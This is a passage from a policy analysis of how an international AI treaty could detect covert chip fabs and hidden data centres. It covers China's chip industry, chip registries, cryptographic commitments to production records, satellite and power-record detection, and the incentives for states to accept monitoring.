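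The cause was the rising cost of high-bandwidth memory. In *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) reported on 25 November 2026 that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making this memory in volume. Huawei was shipping memory of its own, but nobody had named the manufacturer, so outsiders had trouble tracing an important component even in a product that Huawei sells openly. A secret chip programme would face the same shortage, and any foreign memory it bought could reveal it.

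China's position could improve if it learned to make its own advanced lithography machines. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team in Shenzhen had finished a prototype in early 2025. The machine produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not made a working chip by the time the story appeared that December. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took 18 years to get from its first working prototype to commercially available chips.

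China can therefore already make AI chips without American monitors, but not enough of them, and not yet with entirely Chinese equipment. Hardly any other state could do as much alone. The argument that monitoring would push states to hide chip production therefore fails for most countries, because they could get unmonitored chips only by acquiring ones made elsewhere.

### How much of China's expansion is secret?

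China's drive to make its own chips is mostly public policy. China wanted to lead the world in chips and chipmaking equipment long before anyone proposed monitoring AI training, as McGuire (2025) told a US House committee. American controls on both seem to have strengthened that ambition. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Chinese chip output fell by 9.8% in 2022 after the main controls began, its first fall in several years. But it concludes that the controls were also strengthening the drive for domestic supply. When Huawei later released a phone with an advanced Chinese-made processor, CSIS took this as evidence that China was catching up despite the controls.

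The Chinese government sometimes publicizes its progress in chipmaking. In May 2026, two days before President Trump arrived on a state visit, state television showed a Huawei chip laboratory that the public had never seen, according to The Next Web's *Beijing put Huawei’s secret chip lab on national TV* (2026). A government can benefit more from showing rivals that their embargo has failed than from keeping a laboratory secret.

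Parts of the expansion have been secret, though, and they are the closest real cases to a hidden fab. In August 2023, the Semiconductor Industry Association alleged that Huawei was building a secret network of chip plants across China. According to Verdict, which cited Bloomberg, the association said Huawei had acquired two existing plants and was building at least three more. The association warned that this secrecy could help Huawei avoid American sanctions.

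The network did not stay hidden for long. By October 2024, Patel and colleagues had published a partial family tree of the companies involved, along with satellite images of several sites. They estimated that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment that year, up from almost nothing in 2022, which would make it the fourth-largest buyer in the world. More than half of the equipment came from American companies. Nobody could hide plants on that scale from the firms equipping them. If the allegation is right, the network hid who controlled the plants and what they were for, apparently so that it could keep importing machines. A fab cut off from foreign suppliers could not import them even if it hid the same facts.

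American rules made this easier by restricting particular companies and plants. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC fabs connected by an automated track that can carry wafers between them. They regard the pair as effectively one factory, but the rules treated them as separate. One was under tight restrictions because it made advanced chips, while the other could import sophisticated equipment because it officially made only older types. Patel and colleagues doubt that the two shared nothing, but they infer this from the layout and do not document any transfer. A treaty that covered every chip plant in a country would make such distinctions harder to exploit, provided that inspectors could visit both buildings.

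Huawei also obtained advanced chips from TSMC, which operates openly. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei got thousands of wafers through other Chinese companies because TSMC's checks on its final customers were weak. At the time, they thought this was a small amount compared with what SMIC was making for Huawei. Monitoring a fab therefore has to include checking where its chips go.

The Shenzhen lithography project is a better example of concealment. China's ambition to supply itself with chips was public, but according to Reuters the government classified the project and kept it secret even from outsiders who knew the industry well. In April 2025, when the prototype was already running, ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. Yet people who knew about the project described it to reporters within a year of the prototype's completion.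 Foreign intelligence agencies may have known earlier, and other projects may never have leaked. The case shows that a large state can keep a major research effort out of the news for some time, but not that it could keep a working fab secret for the years it would take to supply a large cluster.

All these cases are responses to export controls, which deny China both chips and the machines to make them. Usage monitoring under a treaty could let a country keep buying chips if it accepted the monitors, so the pressure to build a separate industry might be weaker. But a government that already distrusts foreign suppliers might see monitors as another reason to replace them. The Chinese record is good evidence that restrictions encourage domestic production, but poor evidence that they lead to hidden factories, because China has had little need to hide its fabs from anyone except its suppliers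 and their regulators.

### Why a hidden leading-edge fab looks infeasible today

Koopmanschap and Barten judged in July 2026 that a fab capable of making frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to build in secret. They expect this to remain true for the next few years.

They also point to the small number of suppliers at each stage. ASML would know if an undeclared customer ordered one of its most advanced lithography machines, which weigh 180 tons and cost around $250 million each. The finished processors would also need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative to TSMC for the packaging at comparable scale and quality. A state could try to copy all these stages, but Barnett notes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature.

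Scher and Thiergart agree, writing that covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult". They think international regulations backed by whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect an attempt. The 2025 agreement's drafters also consider the supply chain hard to copy in secret. But much of this work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants such an agreement, so there are fewer independent opinions than the number of papers suggests. These opinions are also informed judgments, since nobody has tested how well inspectors would find a hidden fab.

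The judgment is most convincing for a country that would have to import everything. It is less convincing for China, whose emerging domestic supply chain the drafters acknowledge as an exception to their general picture. China already has the engineers, many of the machines, and a large legitimate industry that would make unusual purchases harder to notice. Koopmanschap and Barten considered only technical feasibility, not how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. A Chinese fab that inspectors knew about but could not fully account for seems a more realistic worry than an entirely unknown one.

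A state that hides a fab must also hide a data centre, because the chips are useless for training until someone installs them in one.

Suppose, for illustration, that each secret site has a 70% chance of staying undiscovered for as long as the state needs it. A state with a stock of old, unmonitored chips has to hide only a data centre, so it succeeds 70% of the time. A state that makes its own chips in secret must hide a fab, a memory plant, a packaging plant and a data centre. If the chances are independent, all four stay secret only 24% of the time (0.7⁴).

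Each site's chance of staying hidden would depend on the others'. One informer might expose several sites at once, and a government that had hidden one site well would probably be better than average at hiding the rest. Both effects would raise the 24% somewhat, but adding sites still could not make secrecy easier.

### If violations need fewer chips

Koopmanschap and Barten warn that controls on fabs will weaken as violations require less computing power. A smaller training run needs fewer or less advanced chips, which a smaller and less complex fab can make. They think building such a fab in secret would at some point become feasible.

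Koopmanschap and Barten list four published proposals with a strict limit on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. By the calculation in the 2025 agreement, 16 H100s running under favourable conditions could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. At the same speed per chip, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in two years would take 16,000. Nobody would build a fab to get 16 chips when millions are already in circulation. Even 16,000 is small compared with the hundreds of thousands that smugglers have probably brought into China.

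Koopmanschap and Barten don't expect hidden fabs to be the first problem. As the necessary computing power falls, a fab becomes easier to hide, but a data centre full of existing chips is easier still. A hidden fab would become attractive mainly if inspectors had found most of the existing chips, or if those chips had worn out or become too slow to be useful. Either would take years, and the treaty's members could use that time to start tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips, as Koopmanschap and Barten recommend.

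The nuclear record is a reason not to put this off. Negotiators were right at the time that a complete fuel cycle was too difficult for most states. Baker argues that their mistake was building a system that relied on this remaining true and that governments could not easily change. The assumption that a covert fab is infeasible could also stop being true, particularly if China succeeds in making its own lithography machines and later exports them.

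### Cheating without a secret fab

A state that wanted unmonitored computing power would weigh a hidden fab against two options that require no new manufacturing. It could stockpile chips before a treaty took effect, as Barnett fears, or try to openly negotiate an exemption for the chips it already had. Barnett notes that states may have many AI chips in military data centres that they would be unwilling to let anyone track, and a rival could not easily confirm what those sites contained.

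A state could also build chip plants legally and leave the treaty later. A particular concern in the 2025 draft agreement is that a country might join, build up an AI chip industry under inspection, and then withdraw. Chips bought before withdrawal would be out of date within a few years, but a chip plant could keep making new ones. The draft would therefore approve chip sales between members by default but require the consensus of its executive council for transfers of chipmaking equipment. The council could also limit members' annual AI chip production to keep any of them from building up spare capacity.

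Nuclear history gives some support to this concern, since states have built secret facilities under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. As far as anyone knows, none of them acquired nuclear weapons while still a member. North Korea acquired them several years after publicly announcing that it was leaving.

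## Could hidden chips and factories be found?

A government deciding whether to cheat would have to guess how likely inspectors were to find its hidden chips or factories. Inspectors would be much more likely to find chips made in the future than the millions already sold, because nearly all future chips will start in a few known factories, while those already sold could be almost anywhere.

No inspectors have searched for AI chips under a treaty, so the evidence comes from proposals, export-control cases, and researchers who look for data centres using public records and satellite images.

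### From the wafer to the owner

Inspectors can't draw a fair random sample from a stock of chips they can't count, so Shavit needed a chip registry, which he called a "chip owner directory". Compiling it would involve following each chip from the factory:

1. Governments learn of every new fab by watching who buys lithography equipment. An international group then sets up monitoring there, for instance with continuous video of the key machines.
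2. The fab finishes a wafer, a disc of silicon that holds many chips, and sends it by secure transport to be cut up and packaged.
3. Responsibility passes from one holder to the next. If wafers or chips go missing, the last holder has to answer for them.
4. When a finished chip reaches its owner, the registry links the chip's unique number to that owner, who must report any later sale or damage.

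In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training. Shavit worried more about the later stages of production, which he considered less concentrated. His concern applies less to frontier AI chips, because TSMC also does most of their advanced packaging.

The registry also has to stay accurate, and the random inspections for weight snapshots would help test whether it does. Suppose an owner of 100,000 chips has secretly sold 2% of them. With 62 random inspections a month, as in the earlier example, inspectors would have a 71% chance of asking for at least one missing chip in the first month and a 92% chance over two months. The owner could claim that the chips had been destroyed, but Shavit would have inspectors investigate any large loss.

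### Article VI

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put similar ideas into treaty language in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Article VI, which sets rules for tracking new chips, covers the manufacture of processors and high-bandwidth memory, as well as testing, packaging and assembly. A technical body would coordinate the monitoring and, if a plant closed or switched to other products, oversee the change before monitoring ended.

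The limits on trade in chipmaking equipment are stricter for non-members, since the technical body would normally refuse any transfer to them. In their notes, the drafters suggest starting monitoring with ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines and the plants that make memory and processors.

Inspectors would have to pick out AI chips in plants that also make phone processors. The drafters think finished AI chips are easy to identify, because today's have unusually large amounts of fast memory and special circuits for multiplying grids of numbers. Most of these chips are made with versions of one TSMC process, which probably runs in only two or three plants.

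As a precedent, the drafters cite the 1987 treaty that banned most American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. It allowed inspections of former missile plants for 13 years, and monitors at the gates could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Rival states have therefore accepted long-term monitoring of factories before. But chips are much smaller than missiles, and their function is harder to tell from the outside, so chip inspectors would have to do more of their counting inside the plant.

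The drafters describe halting production at plants where tracking fails. If monitoring production and preventing smuggling both proved infeasible, their more drastic fallback is to ban the production of all new AI chips. A ban would simplify enforcement, since any newly made AI chip would be a violation, whoever owned it. Inspectors would still have to visit fabs to confirm that they were making only other products, and the world would lose the legitimate uses of the chips that were never made. A ban would also not address chips already sold.

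### A fingerprint of TSMC's records

Inspectors who compare chips with a factory's production records have to trust the records, which a dishonest employee or a government could alter. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, Cankaya proposes that TSMC protect its records now by publishing a cryptographic commitment to them.

Modern processors generally carry a permanent number that the fab writes into the silicon during testing. It typically encodes the production batch, the wafer and the chip's position on the wafer. An inspector with inexpensive equipment can read it through test pins on the circuit board, without opening the chip. Cankaya infers from industry practice that TSMC keeps a list of these numbers.

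To make the commitment, TSMC would hash each number, hash the results in pairs, and repeat this until a single short string remained. Together, the hashes form a Merkle tree. TSMC would publish only the final string, with a new one whenever it added a batch of chips. Outsiders would not learn the numbers or how many chips TSMC had made, but any later change to the list would produce a different string. Public logs of website security certificates use the same method and have recorded more than 2.5 billion certificates since 2013.

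If TSMC later showed inspectors the list, the inspectors could recompute the string and compare it with the published one. TSMC could also prove that a particular chip was on the list without revealing the others. For a list of 20 million chips, the proof would need only about 25 hashes, because each level of the tree halves the number of strings.

A match would prove that nobody had altered the list since TSMC published the string, but not that the list was originally complete or where any chip had gone. Cankaya considers a false original list unlikely, since someone would have had to arrange secret production before governments had much reason to want it. That argument is convincing for past production but weaker for future batches, because a government has a motive to leave chips off the list once a treaty is under discussion. The fab would therefore still need inspectors. The commitment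 also wouldn't cover chips from other manufacturers, such as China's SMIC.

Even so, a reliable list would let inspectors know much more precisely what to look for. If it contained 20 million chips and they had scanned 19 million, they would know exactly which million were missing and, with custody records, who last had each one. Cankaya says the commitment would cost practically nothing, and it would be most useful as evidence if TSMC published it before any dispute began.

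### Counting the chips already sold

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems: preventing violations on monitored chips, getting all new chips into monitored sites, and finding existing undeclared chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as violations require less and less computing power. However, the eight treaty proposals they compared focus more on chips already under monitoring.

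One reason for their view is that there is no good fallback if the search fails. Inspectors can cut off power to a known data centre if monitoring fails there, and governments can halt production at a fab if tracking fails. Neither option exists for a data centre that nobody has found. But if tracking of new chips works, the hidden stock can't grow, so inspectors would have to complete the search only once, when the agreement begins.

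To estimate how much could be hidden, Koopmanschap and Barten started from Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025:

| Owner | Chips |
|---|---|
| Named companies | 15.7 million |
| Chinese companies, counted as a group | 1.12 million |
| Others, including small known companies and unknown owners | 3.36 million |
| Total | 20.2 million |

These figures are labeled "chips" but appear to be H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which is consistent with a total of 20 million.

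About 4.5 million therefore have no named owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat this remainder as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

The bound is weaker than it looks, because nobody traced individual chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates total sales and divides them among owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for these figures says that the estimates for Nvidia's largest customers start from Nvidia's statement that its top four or five buyers provided about half of its data-centre revenue. These methods are precise enough to compare Google's holdings with Microsoft's, but not to detect a missing cluster. The estimate for Google's own chips alone runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents,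 a range wider than the million that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for.

Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't mean knowing where it is or what it does. A company in the table might have an unreported site, and under a treaty its government might order it to keep that site secret. Koopmanschap and Barten's bound is therefore more informative about private groups than about states with large chip industries. The Chinese figure also leaves out smuggled chips, for which Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents.

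The count is also almost a year old. If the world's stock has only doubled since then and the shares have stayed the same, about 9 million H100-equivalents now have no named owner.

Another way to look for missing chips is to estimate a country's total from the amount of AI work it does. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* did this for China, assuming that about 20% of installed chips were in use at any given time. Changing that figure by one percentage point moved the result by roughly 186,000 H100-equivalents, so this kind of estimate could not reveal a secret site of 100,000.

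### What satellites can detect

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and a large data centre needs conspicuous equipment to remove it. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and typically has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building can fit into about 2,000 square metres. In America, 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with a row of them is worth investigating.

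A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as many ordinary commercial buildings. One with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container and has no distinctive external features. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but their pictures also show only the exterior, and a state can close its airspace to them.

Koopmanschap and Barten's threshold of 10 megawatts rests largely on one test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program that tries to tell data centres from other buildings. It identified every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

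Four sites are too few to establish a detection rate. A classifier that recognises half of all small data centres would miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also gives no information about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the threshold could lie well below 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the test demonstrates detection is possible above 10 megawatts but does not establish the smallest detectable size. Intelligence agencies may do better than a public research project.

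How much computing power a site gets from a given amount of electricity also depends on its chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, twice the figure Koopmanschap and Barten use. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei's chips would therefore draw about 21 megawatts and be easier to detect. Nvidia's newer chips have the opposite effect, because a B200 does the work of about two and a half H100s on less than twice the power of one. A 10-megawatt site could therefore hold nearly 15,000 H100-equivalents.

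### Finding the right building

Recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than knowing which picture to examine. Epoch AI's public catalogue of large AI data centres covered 15% of the world's AI computing power when Koopmanschap and Barten used it. By September 2026, it covered an estimated 44%, across 86 sites. The increase suggests that the earlier figure reflected how little searching had been done more than how much could be found.

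But the catalogue doesn't test whether deliberately hidden sites could be found. Its researchers find sites through news, satellite images and earlier research, then study permits and company disclosures, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the catalogue. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledged that some sites would be too obscure to appear in news, rumours or databases. It also said that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to significant computing power. Satellite images become reliable at 10 megawatts, so without a lead, researchers may overlook sites they could easily have recognised.

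Once outsiders have a lead, they can learn a lot about a site, as they did at Horinger. Epoch AI estimated its capacity from satellite images, a model of its cooling equipment, and company disclosures. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* identified one building as operating, partly because some of its cooling fans were moving in images from August 2026. Inspectors could use the same methods without China's permission. But Huawei had not kept the site secret, so its discovery is only weak evidence that secret sites could be found.

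**Power records** can narrow the search if utilities share them. Data centres draw a lot of electricity day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide drew more than 10 megawatts, probably an undercount. Factories, smelters and cryptocurrency mines can have similar records, and officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States.

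Visiting all 1,325 likely sites would still be manageable, since ten teams each inspecting one site every working day would finish in about six months. But millions of commercial customers use about as much power as a 100-kilowatt data centre, which could run about 100 H100s. The same teams would need about 400 years to visit a million of them. The 2025 draft agreement would use power records to choose sites for inspection, and suggests visiting every aluminium smelter to check that it is really a smelter.

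**Procurement records** have revealed large projects at the planning stage. Bloomberg found that local authorities in Xinjiang and Qinghai had authorised 39 data centres that were to contain more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. The plans do not show that the companies obtained the chips. Smuggling indictments can show that chips left the legal supply chain, but often not where the chips now run.

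The draft agreement would also give authorities several years of sales records from chip designers and server makers. Even a secret government project will probably have bought chips from a traceable seller at some point. Inspectors from other countries would check samples of the records, because a cheating host government could withhold or alter them.

**Whistleblowers** are first in Scher's list of ways to find covert projects, but the evidence for them comes from other fields. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests also offering asylum to informants and their families. The closest example in the chip industry is the leak about the Shenzhen lithography project. It shows that human sources can expose a well-guarded project, but it came months after the team had finished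 the prototype, so a similar leak would perhaps come too late to stop a training run.

**Intelligence agencies** could combine all these sources with intercepted communications and informants. They have found secret weapons programmes this way, but Scher expects AI research to be harder to detect, because chips and data centres are the only inputs with a noticeable physical footprint. The agencies' capabilities are mostly secret, but the 2025 agreement's drafters think agencies could probably locate data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the same as Koopmanschap and Barten's threshold for satellites.

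Inspectors then have to enter the building, where rows of servers and cooling equipment should make its purpose clear. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever used this power. A similar right in an AI treaty might also go unused if governments weren't confident enough in their evidence to risk a diplomatic crisis.

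### Hidden sites and forbidden training runs

The draft agreement requires members to declare all clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents and move small ones into monitored facilities. The deadline is 120 days, but the appendix allows up to two years to find the smallest clusters. The table compares the appendix's timetable with the time each cluster would need to reach the agreement's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and with Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment of satellite images.

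| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for finding it | Detection by satellite, if not deliberately hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 days | Day 1 | Reliable |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Mostly reliable |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Poor |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Very poor |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Not assessed |

The targets roughly match the training times, so a search that met them would find most clusters at about the moment they could break the limit. The larger clusters would be hard to find in time. Finding a cluster of 10,000 within a week would be impressive intelligence work, but still several days too late to prevent a violation. The drafters therefore want states to start locating clusters of more than 1,000 before the agreement takes effect.

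Most computing power is in large data centres, so inspectors could bring most chips under monitoring early, even if most small clusters took much longer. For small clusters, the draft relies on sales records, mandatory declarations, payments to owners who hand over their chips, and monitoring of the black market.

Deliberate concealment makes all of this less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider a site of 100,000 difficult to hide. They are cautious because the chip count leaves enough unexplained computing power for many such sites, the satellite test covered data centres whose owners were not known to be hiding them, and outsiders can't judge what intelligence agencies would add. They also say they have not investigated concealment thoroughly. Their range therefore describes what the published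 evidence can't exclude, and doesn't imply that such sites exist.

A site of that size would be large enough for a serious violation. At the sustained speed per chip assumed in the first section (40% of the speed used for the table), 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and 100,000 would take 29 days. The larger site could reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest limit in any of the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, in under ten months. A verifier who could find only sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents therefore could not guarantee compliance with any of those limits.

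The same hidden site, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, would be small compared with the frontier. A data centre of that size was the world's largest in September 2024, but by the following June the largest was three times that size. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents if the trend continued. The hidden site would have 4% of that. While open development continues at this pace, such a site is unlikely to produce the world's most capable model. But if a treaty halted large training runs everywhere, the hidden site's owner could overtake its halted competitors with far fewer chips.

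## What would make acceptance more attractive than concealment?

A government would weigh what it would gain by accepting monitoring against what it could do in secret. No government has yet faced that choice, because none has been offered anything in return for accepting usage monitoring. The nearest evidence comes from China's decisions about buying American chips and its talks with the United States about AI in late 2026.

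### Joining, hiding and refusing

| Consideration | Joining looks better if | Hiding looks better if |
|---|---|---|
| Access to chips | Members can buy chips that others can't | The state already has enough chips, or can make them |
| Cost of monitoring | The monitor reveals only whether the owner obeyed the rule | The monitor exposes models, data or military work |
| Chance and penalty of being caught | Inspectors would probably find a hidden site, and other members would respond | Hidden sites are hard to find, or other members would let a violation pass |
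| Confidence in rivals | The state can check that its rivals are complying | The state expects its rivals to cheat |

These considerations affect one another. For example, the obvious penalty for cheating is to cut off the cheater's chip supply, but this would hurt a state that imports all its chips far more than one with its own fabs.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares the problem to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but neither can rely on the other to do so. Suppose two rival states agree to stop large training runs. On some scale of national advantage, each scores 3 if both comply and 1 if both secretly continue. If only one cheats, it scores 4 and the other 0. Each state scores higher by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat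 and end up with 1 instead of 3.

Suppose a state that cheats loses 5 points if inspectors catch it. Cheating then yields fewer points on average than complying once the chance of detection exceeds 20%. But a state that thinks the dangers of AI are exaggerated might value being the only one with a more advanced model at 7 points instead of 4. Inspectors would then need a chance of detection above 80% to deter that state from cheating while its rival complies. These thresholds apply to the chance of finding a hidden site, which is much more uncertain than the chance of catching misuse of declared chips.

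Verification also makes joining safer for a state that intends to comply. If that state learns early that its rival is cheating, it can resume its own training before it falls far behind, so it no longer risks scoring 0.

A state can also refuse monitoring openly, and it then has no inspectors to hide its chips from. China's response to American chips has so far been much closer to open refusal than to concealment.

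### The H20 dispute

The main public test of whether a buyer would trust a rival's chips came on 31 July 2025, shortly after the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 to resume. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip and provide supporting documents. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips (the Chip Security Act had been introduced less than three months earlier). It also said American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies as mature. It did not publish technical evidence that the H20 contained either technology.

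A few days after Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued more broadly against built-in controls in a company blog post. He said a kill switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit, and he cited the Clipper chip as a warning. He did not object to optional software that owners control, such as tools for monitoring a chip's performance.

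Reber's argument is convincing against secret access and remote shutdown, but weaker against a mechanism that the manufacturer discloses, that outsiders can examine, and that only sends reports. Nvidia also had a commercial interest in the argument, since it needed to reassure Chinese customers and discourage Congress from making controls compulsory. Nvidia's location software cannot disable a chip, but the company now plans to require it for some overseas cloud companies, so it no longer treats tracking as purely the owner's choice.

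The Chinese regulator was reacting to a bill that Congress had not passed and to functions that nobody had shown to exist. If suspicion alone can cause a dispute like this, a chip without hidden functions won't reassure a buyer who can't check it.

### What happened to the chips

Security may not have been Beijing's main concern. It was also trying to build up its own chip industry, and an accusation against Nvidia helped it do that whether or not the accusation was true. Nvidia's H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025, a tiny fraction of its earlier sales. Nvidia blamed politics and growing competition in China.

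In January 2026, the US Commerce Department began to consider applications to sell China a better chip, the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful as the H20. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) explains the licence conditions. Sellers had to identify the eventual users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. Total shipments to China could not exceed half of the equivalent American sales. Even so, the paper cites an estimate that Chinese companies could buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that researchers expected China's own fabs to make that year.

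Beijing let in only some of these chips. It reportedly made some approvals conditional on minimum purchases of Chinese chips, and told companies not to buy foreign ones unless strictly necessary. Washington had approved sales to ten companies, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). But in November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Nvidia said that month that it had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason.

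An H200 does arithmetic at about the same speed as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong have nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 (660,000 H100-equivalents). Chinese companies wanted chips badly enough to support a black market of that size, yet their government left almost as much legal computing power in storage.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed the shortage of H200 orders to China's effort to build its own chips. He has a reason to favor that explanation, since the alternative is that American conditions put buyers off, but the evidence mostly fits it. In February, Nvidia's location software appeared to work only on the newer Blackwell chips, so Beijing was probably not holding back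 the H200 to avoid being tracked. A less intrusive monitor might have made little difference. Access to foreign chips is probably a much stronger incentive to accept monitoring for the many countries that have no chip industry to protect.

### Objections to monitoring, and the replies

Evidence detailed enough to show how a company trained a model could also reveal trade secrets that help a competitor copy it. Similarly, a state may feel less secure if it reveals enough to prove its compliance, a problem Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security trade-off. The usual proposed solution is something like Shavit's trusted cluster, which would examine the evidence and release only a verdict on compliance.

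Harack and colleagues propose that both sides build and inspect a data centre together for these checks, and install simple verification devices in the data centres under inspection. They judge that states cannot yet verify rules about data-centre computation but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, and include rapid algorithmic progress, training spread over small sites, and secret military uses of AI that a treaty must also cover. This makes the technical case stronger than it first appears, but the plan still depends on two rivals agreeing to build and inspect a facility together.

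**Government abuse.** A government could use monitoring records to watch companies, researchers or political opponents. Tang and Tran show how a reasonable rule could lead to much wider monitoring. If a customer can split a large job among about ten cloud clusters, the monitoring threshold may have to be about a tenth the size of the job the rule is meant to catch. The provider might also need to compare customers' identities, payments and patterns of use. Most of those affected would be academics, start-ups and ordinary companies.

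Some of the specialists Tang and Tran consulted said that ordinary research uses far less computing power than frontier training, so a well-chosen threshold could exempt it. Another safeguard is joint control of the rules, as in the flexHEG design, where several states would have to sign new firmware. This would protect the states from one another but do little for a citizen whose own government was abusing the records, particularly if the other governments didn't object. Each country would therefore also need laws on who may see the records and how long officials may keep them.

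If one cryptographic key can authorise firmware or licences for millions of chips, a thief who obtains it might be able to disable them all. Designers need to take this part of Nvidia's case most seriously. Requiring several signatures makes theft harder, and leaving out the shutdown function limits the damage. A thief could still make the chips send false reports, which would be bad for a treaty but would not stop a data centre from working.

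Open security designs also help, because outside experts can check them for flaws and hidden functions. OpenTitan, a project that Google and the British non-profit lowRISC helped to start, publishes the design of a small security processor that checks a machine's firmware and protects its keys. Caliptra, from AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, is a similar component designed to be built into larger data-centre chips. Neither measures training, but either could provide the signed reports that a monitor depends on. Nvidia's role in Caliptra also suggests that chip firms will accept published designs for security components even if they keep the rest of the chip secret.

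Joint signing also has a drawback. If both the United States and China had to sign every update, either could delay the fix for a serious flaw, and an unrelated dispute might leave everyone's chips exposed.

**Dependence on a rival's manufacturer.** Publishing a design doesn't prove that a factory followed it. A Chinese inspector could approve every line of an open design and still worry that an American company, or a Taiwanese fab under American pressure, had added something to the finished chip. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), also from the Oxford initiative, examines the points between design and manufacture where someone could tamper with a chip. It finds that no existing countermeasure is enough by itself, and recommends combining several, applying the strictest checks to the chips whose sabotage would do the most harm, and using neutral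 third parties as verifiers. Manufacturers could share data with the verifiers using methods that protect their trade secrets.

The small processors that hold the keys and sign the reports would probably get the strictest checks. They don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so each side could make its own, and a device could combine processors from rival countries, as Petrie and Aarne suggest. The AI chip would remain a problem, because a buyer who trusted the monitor might still fear that the chip beside it contained a hidden off-switch. Verifiable manufacturing could eventually reduce that fear, but it is at a much earlier stage than OpenTitan or Caliptra.

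### Could verification permit looser controls?

Verification might reduce the motive to hide in two ways. If the United States could confirm how Chinese buyers used its chips, it could safely sell them more, and those buyers would have less need for smugglers. And if each country could see that the other had stopped a dangerous kind of training, neither would need a secret programme as insurance. As a precedent for the second effect, Harack and colleagues cite the late Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles made previously unrealistic agreements possible, including the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

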